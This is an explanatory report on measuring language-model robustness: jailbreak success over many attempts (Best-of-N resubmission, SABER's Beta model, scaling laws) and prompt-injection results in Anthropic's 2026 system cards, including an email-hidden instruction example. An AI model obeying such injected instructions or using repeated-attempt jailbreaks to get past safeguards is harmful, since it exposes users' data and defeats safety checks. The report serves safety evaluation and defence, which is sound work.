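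In one fair comparison, the average and the stability constant rank two classifiers in opposite orders. The classifiers in first and third place on the average were trained with the same method and the same three norms, but the first also had extra training data. It had a higher average, 67.8 against 63.5, and a worse stability constant, 1,901 against 1,494. The first-place classifier is the better choice against an attacker who picks evenly from the list of 180, but the third-place one is less prone to a sharp drop when the attacker switches to something the developers didn't train for, at least among attacks of similar difficulty.

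Few attackers would pick evenly from that list, and the average depends on which attacks it includes. Only two of the nine types, elastic and StAdv, move pixels around, and the 16 classifiers resisted those two worst. The classifier ranked seventh overall had the best average ratio on elastic attacks, at 38.5, and the one ranked sixth had the best on StAdv, at 50.4. Both would probably have ranked higher if the benchmark had included more attacks that move pixels.

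## Language models facing repeated jailbreak attempts

A chatbot's output is partly random, so it may answer a harmful request that it refused on an earlier try. Attackers can also vary the wording between tries. Their budget is the number of attempts per request, $N$, and the safety curve is ASR@N, the share of harmful requests that the chatbot answers within $N$ attempts. Most safety benchmarks allow one or a few attempts.

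### Why ASR@1 does not determine ASR@N

In an invented example, model C has an independent 5% chance of answering any harmful request on each attempt, while model D always answers 10% of harmful requests and never answers the rest. After one attempt at each request, C has answered 5% of them and D 10%, so C looks safer. By the third attempt C has answered 14% at least once, which is more than D. After 100 attempts C has answered $1-0.95^{100}=99.4\%$, and D is still at 10%.

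In general, let $\theta_i$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds on request $i$. If attempts are independent, the request survives $N$ of them with probability $(1-\theta_i)^N$, so over $n$ requests

$$\text{ASR@}N=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-\theta_i)^N.$$

ASR@1 is the average of the $\theta_i$, while ASR@N also depends on their spread. For a given average $m$, ASR@N is highest, at $1-(1-m)^N$, when all requests are equally hard, and lowest, at $m$, when attempts on each request either always succeed or always fail. So a model with an ASR@1 of 5% could have an ASR@100 anywhere from 5% to 99.4%.

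Real defences can differ in this way too. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two defences for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The first stopped 99.8% of single attempts and the second stopped 95.6%. Over 100 attempts per request, though, the first let through 12 of the 100 requests and the second let through 10. The second defence failed on about 22 times as many single attempts, but all of those failures fell on ten requests, which must have got through 44% of the time on average.

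### Many exponentials can add up to a power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple attack in which a program makes small random changes to the text of a request and resubmits it until the model complies. The researchers tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them when asked once in plain wording, 41% after 100 altered versions and 78% after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro started at 0% and reached 50%.

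For many models the curve was close to

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)\approx aN^{-b}.$$

When ASR@N is near 1, the left side is approximately the share of requests for which no jailbreak attempt has yet worked, and this share therefore shrinks as a power of $N$. Hughes and colleagues fitted this law to the first 1,000 attempts on text requests and used it to predict ASR@10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were too low for the models that ultimately failed most.

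They found that $b$ was similar for many models, while $a$ varied a lot. Two curves with the same $b$ and different $a$ never cross, so the models rank the same at any budget. If $b$ differs, the curves cross exactly once, at $N=(a_1/a_2)^{1/(b_1-b_2)}$, although that $N$ may be outside the range anyone cares about.

The unbroken share follows a power law even though each request's chance of survival, $(1-\theta_i)^N$, falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential fall on individual requests and traced the power law to the requests that are hardest to break. After $N$ attempts, nearly all requests with $\theta$ well above $1/N$ have broken and nearly all those with $\theta$ well below it have survived, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with $\theta$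 below $1/N$. If the density of requests near $\theta = 0$ is proportional to $\theta^{b-1}$, that share shrinks like $N^{-b}$.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this condition is sufficient and, with mild extra assumptions, necessary. The condition also explains why Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, was an exception in the original data. The model failed on every request within the allowed attempts, so it had no group of very hard requests to slow the curve, and its ASR rose faster than any power law.

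### The SABER model

The predictions from small tests in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, by Mingqian Feng and colleagues, come from a method called SABER. It assumes that the success probabilities $\theta$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

$$f(\theta)=\frac{\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

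The constant $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes the total probability 1. A small $\alpha$ puts many requests close to zero, where they are very hard to break, and a small $\beta$ puts many close to one. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is ASR@1.

To find the unbroken share after $N$ attempts, average the survival probability over this distribution:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\int_0^1(1-\theta)^N f(\theta)\,d\theta=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

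The integral is easy because the factor $(1-\theta)^N$ only raises an exponent that is already there, from $\beta-1$ to $\beta+N-1$. The result can be rewritten with the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

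The last step relies on the second ratio approaching $N^{-\alpha}$ for large $N$. Hughes and colleagues found the same power law by fitting curves, with $b$ in place of $\alpha$.

A larger $\alpha$ means that risk grows faster with the number of attempts. Each doubling of $N$ multiplies the unbroken share by about $2^{-\alpha}$, which halves the share when $\alpha=1$ but cuts it by only 7% when $\alpha=0.1$. Two models with $(\alpha,\beta)$ of $(1,19)$ and $(0.1,1.9)$ both have an ASR@1 of 5%, but their ASR@100 values are 84% and 34%, respectively. Feng and colleagues write in one sentence that risk grows rapidly when $\alpha$ is small, but their formula gives the reverse.

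To apply the method, a tester makes $n$ attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. The most accurate version then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only $\alpha$ to extend it:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, random text changes left 16.7% of requests unbroken on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini after 200 attempts, and the fitted $\alpha$ was 0.37. After five times as many attempts (1,000), $0.2^{0.37}=55\%$ of those requests should remain unbroken, or 9.2% of all requests. The measured figure was 7.4%.

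### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested the method on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. The attacks were random text changes, a language model trained to write text to add to the request (ADV-LLM), and another trained to reword the request (Jailbreak-R1). The models were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, both small by 2026 standards. The researchers made 10,000 attempts per request to measure ASR@1000 accurately, then tried to predict it from a random 100 of those attempts.

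SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a baseline that takes each request's observed success rate as exact. The baseline misjudges hard requests because it treats a request as unbreakable if every observed attempt fails. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail, but a 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds. SABER uses the overall pattern of success counts to estimate how many of the requests with no observed successes are breakable.

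### Rankings of attacks and rankings of models

The ranking of attack methods changed within a small number of attempts. With one attempt per request on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often than random text changes, but by 15 attempts random changes had overtaken it. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for random changes. ADV-LLM succeeded on some requests almost every time and on others almost never, so repeating it helped little.

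The ranking of the attacks can reverse without the ranking of the models reversing, so the next table compares the two models under each attack, with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. The figures for one attempt are the means of the fitted Beta distributions, and those for 1,000 attempts are measured.

| Attack | GPT-4.1-mini, 1 attempt | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 attempt | GPT-4.1-mini, 1,000 attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 attempts |
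|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 27% | 68% | 75.16% | 100% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 20% | 10% | 99.97% | 98.66% |
| Random text changes | 15% | 5% | 92.62% | 97.55% |

GPT-4.1-mini looks safer than Llama-3.1-8B under ADV-LLM but less safe under Jailbreak-R1, at both budgets. ADV-LLM's perfect score against Llama-3.1-8B is partly due to its developers having trained it against a close relative, Llama-3-8B. Under Jailbreak-R1, the gap at 1,000 attempts is only about two requests out of 159, because the attack succeeds on nearly every request for both models.

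Under random text changes, Llama fails less often than the other model at one attempt but more often at 1,000. The fitted curves cross at about 50 attempts, when each model has failed on roughly 71% of requests. The table below applies the usual summaries to this attack. Only the failure rates at 1,000 attempts and the figure of 484 were measured directly, and the rest come from the fits.

| Summary | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Looks safer |
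|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at 1 attempt | 15% | 5% | Llama |
| Failure rate at 1,000 attempts | 93% | 98% | GPT |
| Area from 1 to 1,000, logarithmic axis | 60% | 56% | Llama |
| Area from 1 to 1,000, linear axis | 85% | 91% | GPT |
| Attempts until 50% of requests break | about 10 | about 19 | Llama |
| Attempts until 95% of requests break | about 2,900 | 484 | GPT |

These gaps are modest. At 1,000 attempts the difference is about eight requests. If every attacker makes either 1 attempt or 1,000, Llama has the lower expected failure rate as long as fewer than about two thirds make 1,000. A company that blocks accounts after a few suspicious requests would have reason to prefer Llama. Someone releasing a model for download can't block anyone, so they would have reason to prefer the model that fails less often at 1,000 attempts.

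The result can depend much more on the attack. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, letting each attack query the model up to 100 times per request. Random text changes broke 71% of requests on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 54.5% on GPT-4o. TAP, an attack in which a second language model searches for better wordings, broke 22.5% on gpt-oss-120b and 85% on GPT-4o. So GPT-4o looks safer by 16.5 points against random text changes, while gpt-oss-120b looks safer by 62.5 points against TAP.

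The two models have nearly the same worst-case score, because the strongest of the 11 attacks succeeded on 97% of requests to gpt-oss-120b and 98.5% of requests to GPT-4o. Someone who expects only unsophisticated attackers might still care about the difference between the models, but neither is safe against an attacker who can choose among all 11 attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, notes that curves of this kind depend on the attack and the judge as well as the model. A later section covers how much judges disagree.

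### Counting the attempts needed

Solving SABER's formula for $N$ gives the number of attempts needed to break a share $\tau$ of requests:

$$N_\tau\approx n\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

This percentile score is useful when failure rates bunch up near 100%. Under Jailbreak-R1, the two models' ASR@1000 scores differ by only 1.3 points, but Llama has a clear advantage in the number of attempts needed. Llama took 320 attempts to reach a 95% failure rate, whereas GPT-4.1-mini had already passed 98% at 200.

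Predictions of this score are less reliable than predictions of ASR. From 200 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated that random text changes would need 466 attempts to break 95% of requests on Llama, close to the true 484. Their estimate for Jailbreak-R1, 382, was 19% too high.

Longer extrapolations can be less accurate, because the exponent $1/\alpha$ magnifies small errors. On GPT-4.1-mini with random text changes, the fitted curve gives an ASR@1000 of about 90%, a little over 2 points below the measured value. That error roughly doubles the estimated number of attempts needed to reach 95%, from about 2,900 (starting from the measured ASR@1000) to about 6,000 (using the fitted curve alone).

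He and colleagues report the average number of queries used per request, stopping at the first success or after 100 queries. This average is the area under the safety curve, measured in queries, because it equals 1 plus the sum of the shares of requests still unbroken after 1, 2, and so on up to 99 queries.

The average number of queries can rank models differently from ASR@100. Under random text changes, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed on 93% of requests within 100 queries and the 8-billion version on 96%, so the larger model looks safer by ASR@100. But the larger model took 23.0 queries on average and the smaller one 27.4, which makes the smaller model look safer. These averages correspond to average failure rates of 78% and 73% over query budgets from 1 to 99. The 3-point gap at 100 queries is only six requests, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

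### A discount for extra attempts

Menon and Cheng discount successes that needed extra queries by up to 20%, and this can change which attack looks stronger. Against Mistral-7B, PAIR had an ordinary success rate of 31%, compared with 25% for PAP, a rewriting attack that queries the model only once. The discount lowered PAIR to 24.8% and left PAP unchanged. The order also reversed against Vicuna-7B, where PAIR fell from 17% to 13.6% and PAP stayed at 16.2%.

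These reversals depend on every PAIR success receiving the full penalty. If Menon and Cheng had penalised each success only for the queries made up to that point, PAIR might have stayed ahead. The discount didn't change the order of the three models under any attack.

The quadratic formula fits poorly with Menon and Cheng's argument that every query risks detection, because it barely penalises early queries and penalises later ones increasingly heavily. An attacker who uses half the allowance loses 5%, and one who uses all of it loses 20%. If each query carried the same independent risk of detection, and the total risk over the full allowance were 20%, an attacker who used half the allowance would lose 10.6%. The quadratic formula would suit an operator whose suspicion builds up over many queries.

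The discount also depends on the fraction of allowed iterations used, and the limit differs between attacks. GCG was allowed 250 iterations and PAIR 20, so a success on the last iteration is discounted by 20% for both, although GCG took more than twelve times as many iterations. A fixed deduction per query would fit the detection argument better, but setting it would require evidence about how quickly real operators notice an attack.

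### When the curve does not follow the formula

A single Beta distribution doesn't fit well when requests split into an easy group and a hard group. It can have peaks at 0 and 1, but it can't represent one cluster of requests that break on 80% of attempts and another that break on 1%. Five of the six fits with HarmBench's judge passed a statistical test of the Beta assumption. The exception was Jailbreak-R1 against Llama, where SABER's prediction was still only 2.3 points off.

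Zhang and colleagues reported a worse case, in which the fit missed even the data it was based on. They allowed for a share of requests that never succeed and fitted a Beta distribution to the rest, an extension that Feng and colleagues also describe. For one defended model, the fit gave an ASR@100 of 55.3%, but the measured value was 67.0%. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts.

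All of these formulas also assume that attempts are independent, but near-copies of one prompt tend to fail together. In an early version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that their 100 attempts were one attempt repeated, because neither the prompt nor the model's random choices changed. Counting how many different responses the model gave is a simple way to check for this.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve at large budgets. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that it takes one of two forms, depending on the hardest requests. Let $e^{-\mu}$ be the highest chance of a safe answer that any request approaches. For large $N$,

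$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx c\,e^{-\mu N}N^{-\nu},$$

where $c$ and $\nu$ depend on how many requests lie close to that limit. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and the unbroken share shrinks as a power of $N$. If every request has at least some minimum chance of breaking, $\mu$ is positive and the exponential factor eventually takes over. Model C is the extreme case, with a 5% chance on every request.

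In their experiments, adding an attack string to the request changed ASR growth in weaker models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, from a slow power law to a faster exponential. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law even under attack. If two models do differ in this way, the one with exponential growth will look less safe after enough attempts, however low its ASR@1.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, challenges both forms. Any test has a finite number of requests, and one of them is the hardest. Once the others have broken, the curve depends only on that request and falls exponentially. The size of the test set could therefore cause the change from a power law to an exponential. In support of this, Biroli found that the change came earlier in smaller random subsets of the requests.

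The exponent wasn't constant before that point either. On Qwen2.5-3B, it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one in which the logarithm of a request's success probability follows a bell curve. Both versions were fitted to at most 100 attempts and then used to predict up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the bell-curve version's predictions of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta version's by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

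This matters little for the smaller Qwen model, because the two predictions diverge only once fewer than 0.1% of requests are expected to survive. The main experiments also added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an attacker can't do through an ordinary chatbot. But a rising exponent would help explain why SABER's remaining errors are more often underestimates of the attack success rate than overestimates.

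In Biroli's model, a language model looks worse at small attempt budgets and better at large ones if its requests vary widely in how hard they are to jailbreak. Suppose each attempt at a typical request has a 1% chance of succeeding on either of two language models, but the logarithms of these chances have a standard deviation of 0.5 across requests on the first and 2 on the second. After one attempt per request, the first fails on about 1% of requests and the second on about 6%. After 1,000 attempts, the first fails on 99.8% and the second on about 89%. The order reverses because the second model's easiest requests succeed almost at once, while its hardest can withstand thousands of attempts.

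## Prompt-injection results in Anthropic's 2026 system cards

The attackers in the previous section put harmful requests to a chatbot directly. In a prompt injection, the attacker instead hides an instruction in something the model will read while working for someone else. The targets are agents, language models that can act through software, for example by editing code, clicking through windows on a computer or browsing the web. Suppose an attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to the attacker's address. If the recipient asks an agent to summarise the inbox and the agent follows the hidden instruction, the attacker gets the messages.

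Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card with each new model and includes data on how often prompt-injection attacks succeed. Its 2026 cards give at least two summaries for most tests, and which model looks safer sometimes depends on the summary.

### An attacker that practises on the test

Many of the figures come from Shade, an attack program made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade combines automated search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and ideas from human attackers. Anthropic uses an adaptive attacker because a model that resists every known attack on a fixed list may still obey a new one.

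Anthropic describes the threat model as "deliberately permissive". Shade practises on the same scenarios that Gray Swan then uses for the test, and it gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they don't know exactly how the victim has set up the agent and because repeated attempts make detection more likely.

In one respect, though, Shade is weaker than a real attacker could be. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged against the new one. A real attacker could practise on the current model, since anyone can buy access to it. A new model's low failure rate may therefore be partly due to Shade having been trained on older models.

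The choice of attacker can matter far more than the choice of summary. Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the original Shade attacker succeeded in 7% of computer-use scenarios within 200 attempts when the model ran in standard mode without added safeguards. Anthropic judged that test too easy and asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of the attacker, which succeeded in 86%.

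### One attempt and 200 attempts

The February card gives success rates for an attacker with one attempt and for one with 200 attempts. The second figure is ASR@200, measured over scenarios instead of requests. The table shows the 200-attempt results for computer use without safeguards. In extended thinking, the model writes out its reasoning at length before it acts.

| Model and mode | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | Scenarios broken |
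|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 19.0% | 92.9% | 13 of 14 |
| Opus 4.5, standard | 35.4% | 85.7% | 12 of 14 |
| Opus 4.6, standard | 20.0% | 85.7% | 12 of 14 |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 41.8% | 92.9% | 13 of 14 |
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 28.0% | 78.6% | 11 of 14 |
| Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% | 11 of 14 |

The counts in the last column are inferred. Every rate at 200 attempts is a multiple of 1/14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios.

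In standard mode, Sonnet 4.5 looks safer than Opus 4.5 by 16 points at one attempt and less safe by 7 points at 200. The gap at 200 attempts amounts to one scenario out of 14. The gap at one attempt is better supported, because 19.0% is not a multiple of 1/14 and must therefore be an average over many attempts per scenario, probably all 200. That average still covers only 14 scenarios, so it is good evidence about those scenarios but weaker evidence about others.

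Opus 4.5 resisted all 200 attempts in two scenarios but failed on about 41% of attempts in the other 12. Sonnet 4.5 failed in all but one scenario, though only on about a fifth of attempts. If every attacker makes either 1 attempt or 200, Sonnet 4.5 has the lower expected failure rate as long as fewer than about 70% make 200.

This reversal disappears with extended thinking, where Opus 4.5 does better than Sonnet 4.5 at both attempt budgets. Thinking more than doubled Sonnet 4.5's failure rate at one attempt, from 19.0% to 41.8%, but lowered the rate for both Opus models. In coding, it lowered Sonnet 4.5's rate too, from 31.6% to 18.3%. The reversal therefore depends on one unusually good result for Sonnet 4.5 and one scenario at 200 attempts.

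The comparison between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor is more useful to a customer. With extended thinking, the upgrade cut the attack success rate on one attempt from 28.0% to 17.8%, but an attacker with 200 attempts broke 11 of 14 scenarios on both models. The upgrade is therefore a clear improvement when measured at one attempt and no improvement when measured at 200.

In coding, the three models' curves don't cross, so any summary of them ranks the models in the same order. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack. The attack success rate rose from 0.3% at one attempt to 10.0% at 200 for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, and from 18.3% to 70.0% for Sonnet 4.5.

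### Successful attempts and broken scenarios

By July, Anthropic had changed the labels. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an attempt-level rate, the share of all attempts that succeeded, and a scenario-level rate, the share of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once. The attempt-level rate is an average over attempts, like the one-attempt figure from February. With 200 attempts per scenario, the scenario-level rate is the same measure as ASR@200.

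The next table shows the coding results with thinking. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and the company offers it only to approved organisations. Probes are an added safeguard. They check each file, web page or other retrieved content before the model acts on it, and flag anything that resembles an injected instruction.

| Model | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, probes | Scenarios, probes |
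|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |

With probes on, Sonnet 5 has half the attempt-level attack success rate of Opus 5, but the attacker broke one more scenario on it. Each rate covers 8,000 attempts, which works out to about 14 successes across four scenarios for Opus 5 and about 7 across five scenarios for Sonnet 5. The attacker must therefore have succeeded only once in 200 attempts in at least three of Sonnet 5's five broken scenarios.

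This reversal is so small that it depends on how many attempts the test allows. With only 100 attempts per scenario, the attacker would have broken an average of about 3 scenarios on Sonnet 5 and between 2.5 and 3.6 on Opus 5, depending on how the 14 successes were spread, so either model could have looked safer.

The same pattern appears in Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1, with even smaller numbers. In computer use without probes, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario, while 5 succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 looks safer when counting successful attempts, but Opus 5 looks safer when counting scenarios with at least one success. Anthropic says the difference in attempts is indistinguishable from noise, and the same is surely true of a difference of one scenario.

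Even with larger samples, the two rates would measure different risks. An attacker targeting one company can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, so the scenario-level rate is the better guide to that company's risk. Other attackers want as many victims as possible. Anthropic points out that a single malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page, so an attacker can reach thousands of agents without trying any of them twice. The attempt-level rate is closer to the share of agents this attacker would hijack. It probably understates that share, because it averages over strong and weak attack texts and a sensible attacker would post the strongest one.

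### When a safeguard appears to make things worse

With probes added, Mythos 5's attempt-level rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. That rise is more likely due to chance than to the probes making the model less safe, because the runs with and without probes were separate and a model's output varies from run to run.

Scenarios that are very hard to break make the count of broken scenarios especially unstable. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts will break the scenario in 63% of runs. With six such scenarios in the test, the counts from two runs of an identical system would differ by three or more about one time in eight. The number of successful attempts also changed very little, from about 36 to 33, so these results are little evidence that probes helped or harmed Mythos 5 in coding. Probes clearly helped Opus 4.8, cutting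 successful attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%.

A mistake in the July tests shows how much the number of broken scenarios can vary between similar runs. Gray Swan later found that its Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking" had used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason. Opus 5's two coding runs without probes, one with each label, therefore both had thinking available. The attacker broke 13 scenarios in one and 8 in the other. The runs were not exact repeats, but the five-scenario gap is larger than in any of the scenario-level reversals so far.

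The mistake also hid a real weakness. With thinking properly switched off, Opus 5's attempt-level rate in computer use was 3.57%, about nine times the 0.39% in the July card. (The new run also used a slightly different set-up, described below.)

### The Gray Swan benchmarks

Gray Swan also runs benchmarks of human-written attacks, which allow comparisons with other companies' models. Until 2026 Anthropic reported results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART), which Gray Swan developed with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its attacks came from a public arena where thousands of experts try to break leading models. The results covered 1, 10 and 100 attempts in 19 scenarios.

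In the February results on ART, Opus 4.6 failed 21.7% of the time at 100 attempts with extended thinking and 14.8% without it, although thinking had made earlier Claude models safer. Anthropic did not see this pattern in its other prompt-injection tests. It was still looking for the cause in February, but its investigation was limited because it had no access to the benchmark's scenarios or the model's responses. With 19 scenarios, the gap amounts to little more than one scenario, so it may not reflect a real weakness.

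Anthropic has since retired ART, saying that Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases, so the benchmark was of little use for comparing them with each other or with competitors. Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark (IPI), has more varied and realistic scenarios, includes computer use, and needs fewer attempts to distinguish between models. Gray Swan built it with the British institute, its American counterpart and several developers, using attacks from a public competition. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models.

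The change also cut the largest reported budget from 100 attempts to 15. The smaller budget suits a benchmark for telling models apart, but it hides any crossing of their curves after 15 attempts. In the previous section's example, two models' curves crossed at about 50 attempts, so a test that stopped at 15 would have missed it.

The way Gray Swan collects attacks also affects the ranking. Competitors write attacks for the particular models in the competition, so those models usually do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that were not included. In July, Anthropic warned that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable for this reason. In the Fable 5.1 card, it left out every model that competitors had targeted, which let it include nine more scenarios and about 670 more attacks.

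On the enlarged benchmark, Opus 5's failure rate at 15 attempts was 4.8%, compared with 2.0% in July. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the model, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase. Scores from the two editions therefore aren't comparable.

### Four tests and four rankings

Anthropic calls each type of environment an agent works in a surface. In the July card, it tests coding and computer use with Shade, and browser use with attacks from professional testers, who get 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The next table lists the attempt-level rates from these tests beside the Gray Swan results, with thinking on and no safeguards against prompt injection.

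| Test | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan IPI, 15 attempts | 2.0% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Coding | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.45% | 7.03% |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 2.25% | 0.82% | 7.14% |
| Browser use | 3.70% | 0.93% | 29.7% | 31.5% |

Each test ranks the four models in a different order. Of the six possible pairs of models, four switch order between the Gray Swan benchmark and coding. Three pairs switch between the benchmark and browser use, and three between coding and computer use. The lowest count is one pair, both between coding and browser use and between the benchmark and computer use.

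Many of these switches involve near-ties. In coding, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are within a quarter of a percentage point of each other, so their order means little. On the benchmark, Opus 4.8 beats Sonnet 5 by only 0.4 points.

The contrast between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is larger. Opus 5 has about a third of Sonnet 5's failure rate on the benchmark but four times its rate in browser use. However, the testers broke nearly as many browser scenarios on Sonnet 5 as on Opus 5, 9 of 129 compared with 11, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the scenarios that broke, about four of the 10 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, and usually just one against Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 also did better in a later run with 110 scenarios, where 2 broke, compared with 7 on Opus 5. Sonnet 5 is probably safer in browser use, mostly because attacks on it succeed less often, and much less because fewer scenarios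 have a weakness at all.

In browser use, the testers broke 71 of 129 scenarios with Mythos 5, compared with 11 with Opus 5, a difference that can't be due to chance. The two models had similar results in coding, in computer use and on the benchmark, so a customer who looked only at those three tests would have had no warning of the difference in browser use.

### The weakest surface

The same agent may write code and browse the web, and an attacker can choose where to plant a malicious instruction. This is a reason to look at worst-surface risk, the highest failure rate across the surfaces an agent uses. It is a worst-case score taken over surfaces instead of attacks. The table compares worst-surface risk with the plain average for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 across coding, computer use and browser use, using the July results with thinking.

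| Summary over three surfaces | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempt-level rate, no safeguards | 1.60% | 1.16% | Sonnet 5 |
| Average scenario-level rate, no safeguards | 16.1% | 17.7% | Opus 5 |
| Worst attempt-level rate, no safeguards | 3.70% | 2.25% | Sonnet 5 |
| Worst scenario-level rate, no safeguards | 32.5% | 28.6% | Sonnet 5 |
| Worst attempt-level rate, with safeguards | 0.25% | 1.46% | Opus 5 |
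| Worst scenario-level rate, with safeguards | 10.0% | 28.6% | Opus 5 |

Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 looks safer on three of the four summaries, though all the gaps are small. With safeguards, Opus 5's worst surface is safer than Sonnet 5's by either measure, mainly because no browser attack succeeded against either model. Without safeguards, browser use was Opus 5's worst surface by attempts. Anthropic protects it with auto mode, which adds to the probes a second filter that blocks dangerous actions.

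With safeguards on, Sonnet 5 is weakest in computer use, where about 41 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, compared with 7 for Opus 5. The successes came from only four scenarios on Sonnet 5 and one on Opus 5, so the size of Opus 5's advantage is uncertain. Still, the rows with safeguards are the relevant ones for customers of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, because Cowork always runs at least the probes. The rows without safeguards are more relevant to developers whose own agents run without such filters.

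Worst-surface scores have their own weakness here, because the attackers and the number of attempts differ between surfaces. Shade gets 200 attempts per scenario in coding, and the professional testers get 10 in browser use. A model's worst surface may simply be the one where Anthropic used the strongest attacker or allowed the most attempts. Comparing two models on the same surface avoids this problem.

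### A stronger attacker and a substitute model

The card for Fable 5.1 changes the coding results in two ways. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with stricter safeguards for general release. These include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about hacking or biology and pass them to another model, usually the older Opus 4.8. Unlike earlier tests, the new ones include this substitution because customers will experience it.

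Gray Swan also trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers it far more permissive than realistic threats but plans to make it the main coding test. The table shows attempt-level rates with thinking on, followed by how many of the 40 scenarios were broken.

| Model | Old attacker, no probes | Old attacker, probes | New attacker, no probes | New attacker, probes |
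|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The July reversal between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 no longer appears. With the old attacker and probes, Sonnet 5 is now ahead both per attempt and per scenario. Neither model has changed, but Opus 4.8 now handles 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5.

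A larger reversal takes its place. Without probes, Opus 5 looks nearly 7 points safer than Fable 5.1 under the old attacker, but Fable 5.1 looks 34 points safer under the new one. Both gaps are based on thousands of attempts, and adding probes doesn't change which model looks safer under either attacker, so this reversal is much better supported than those that depend on a single scenario.

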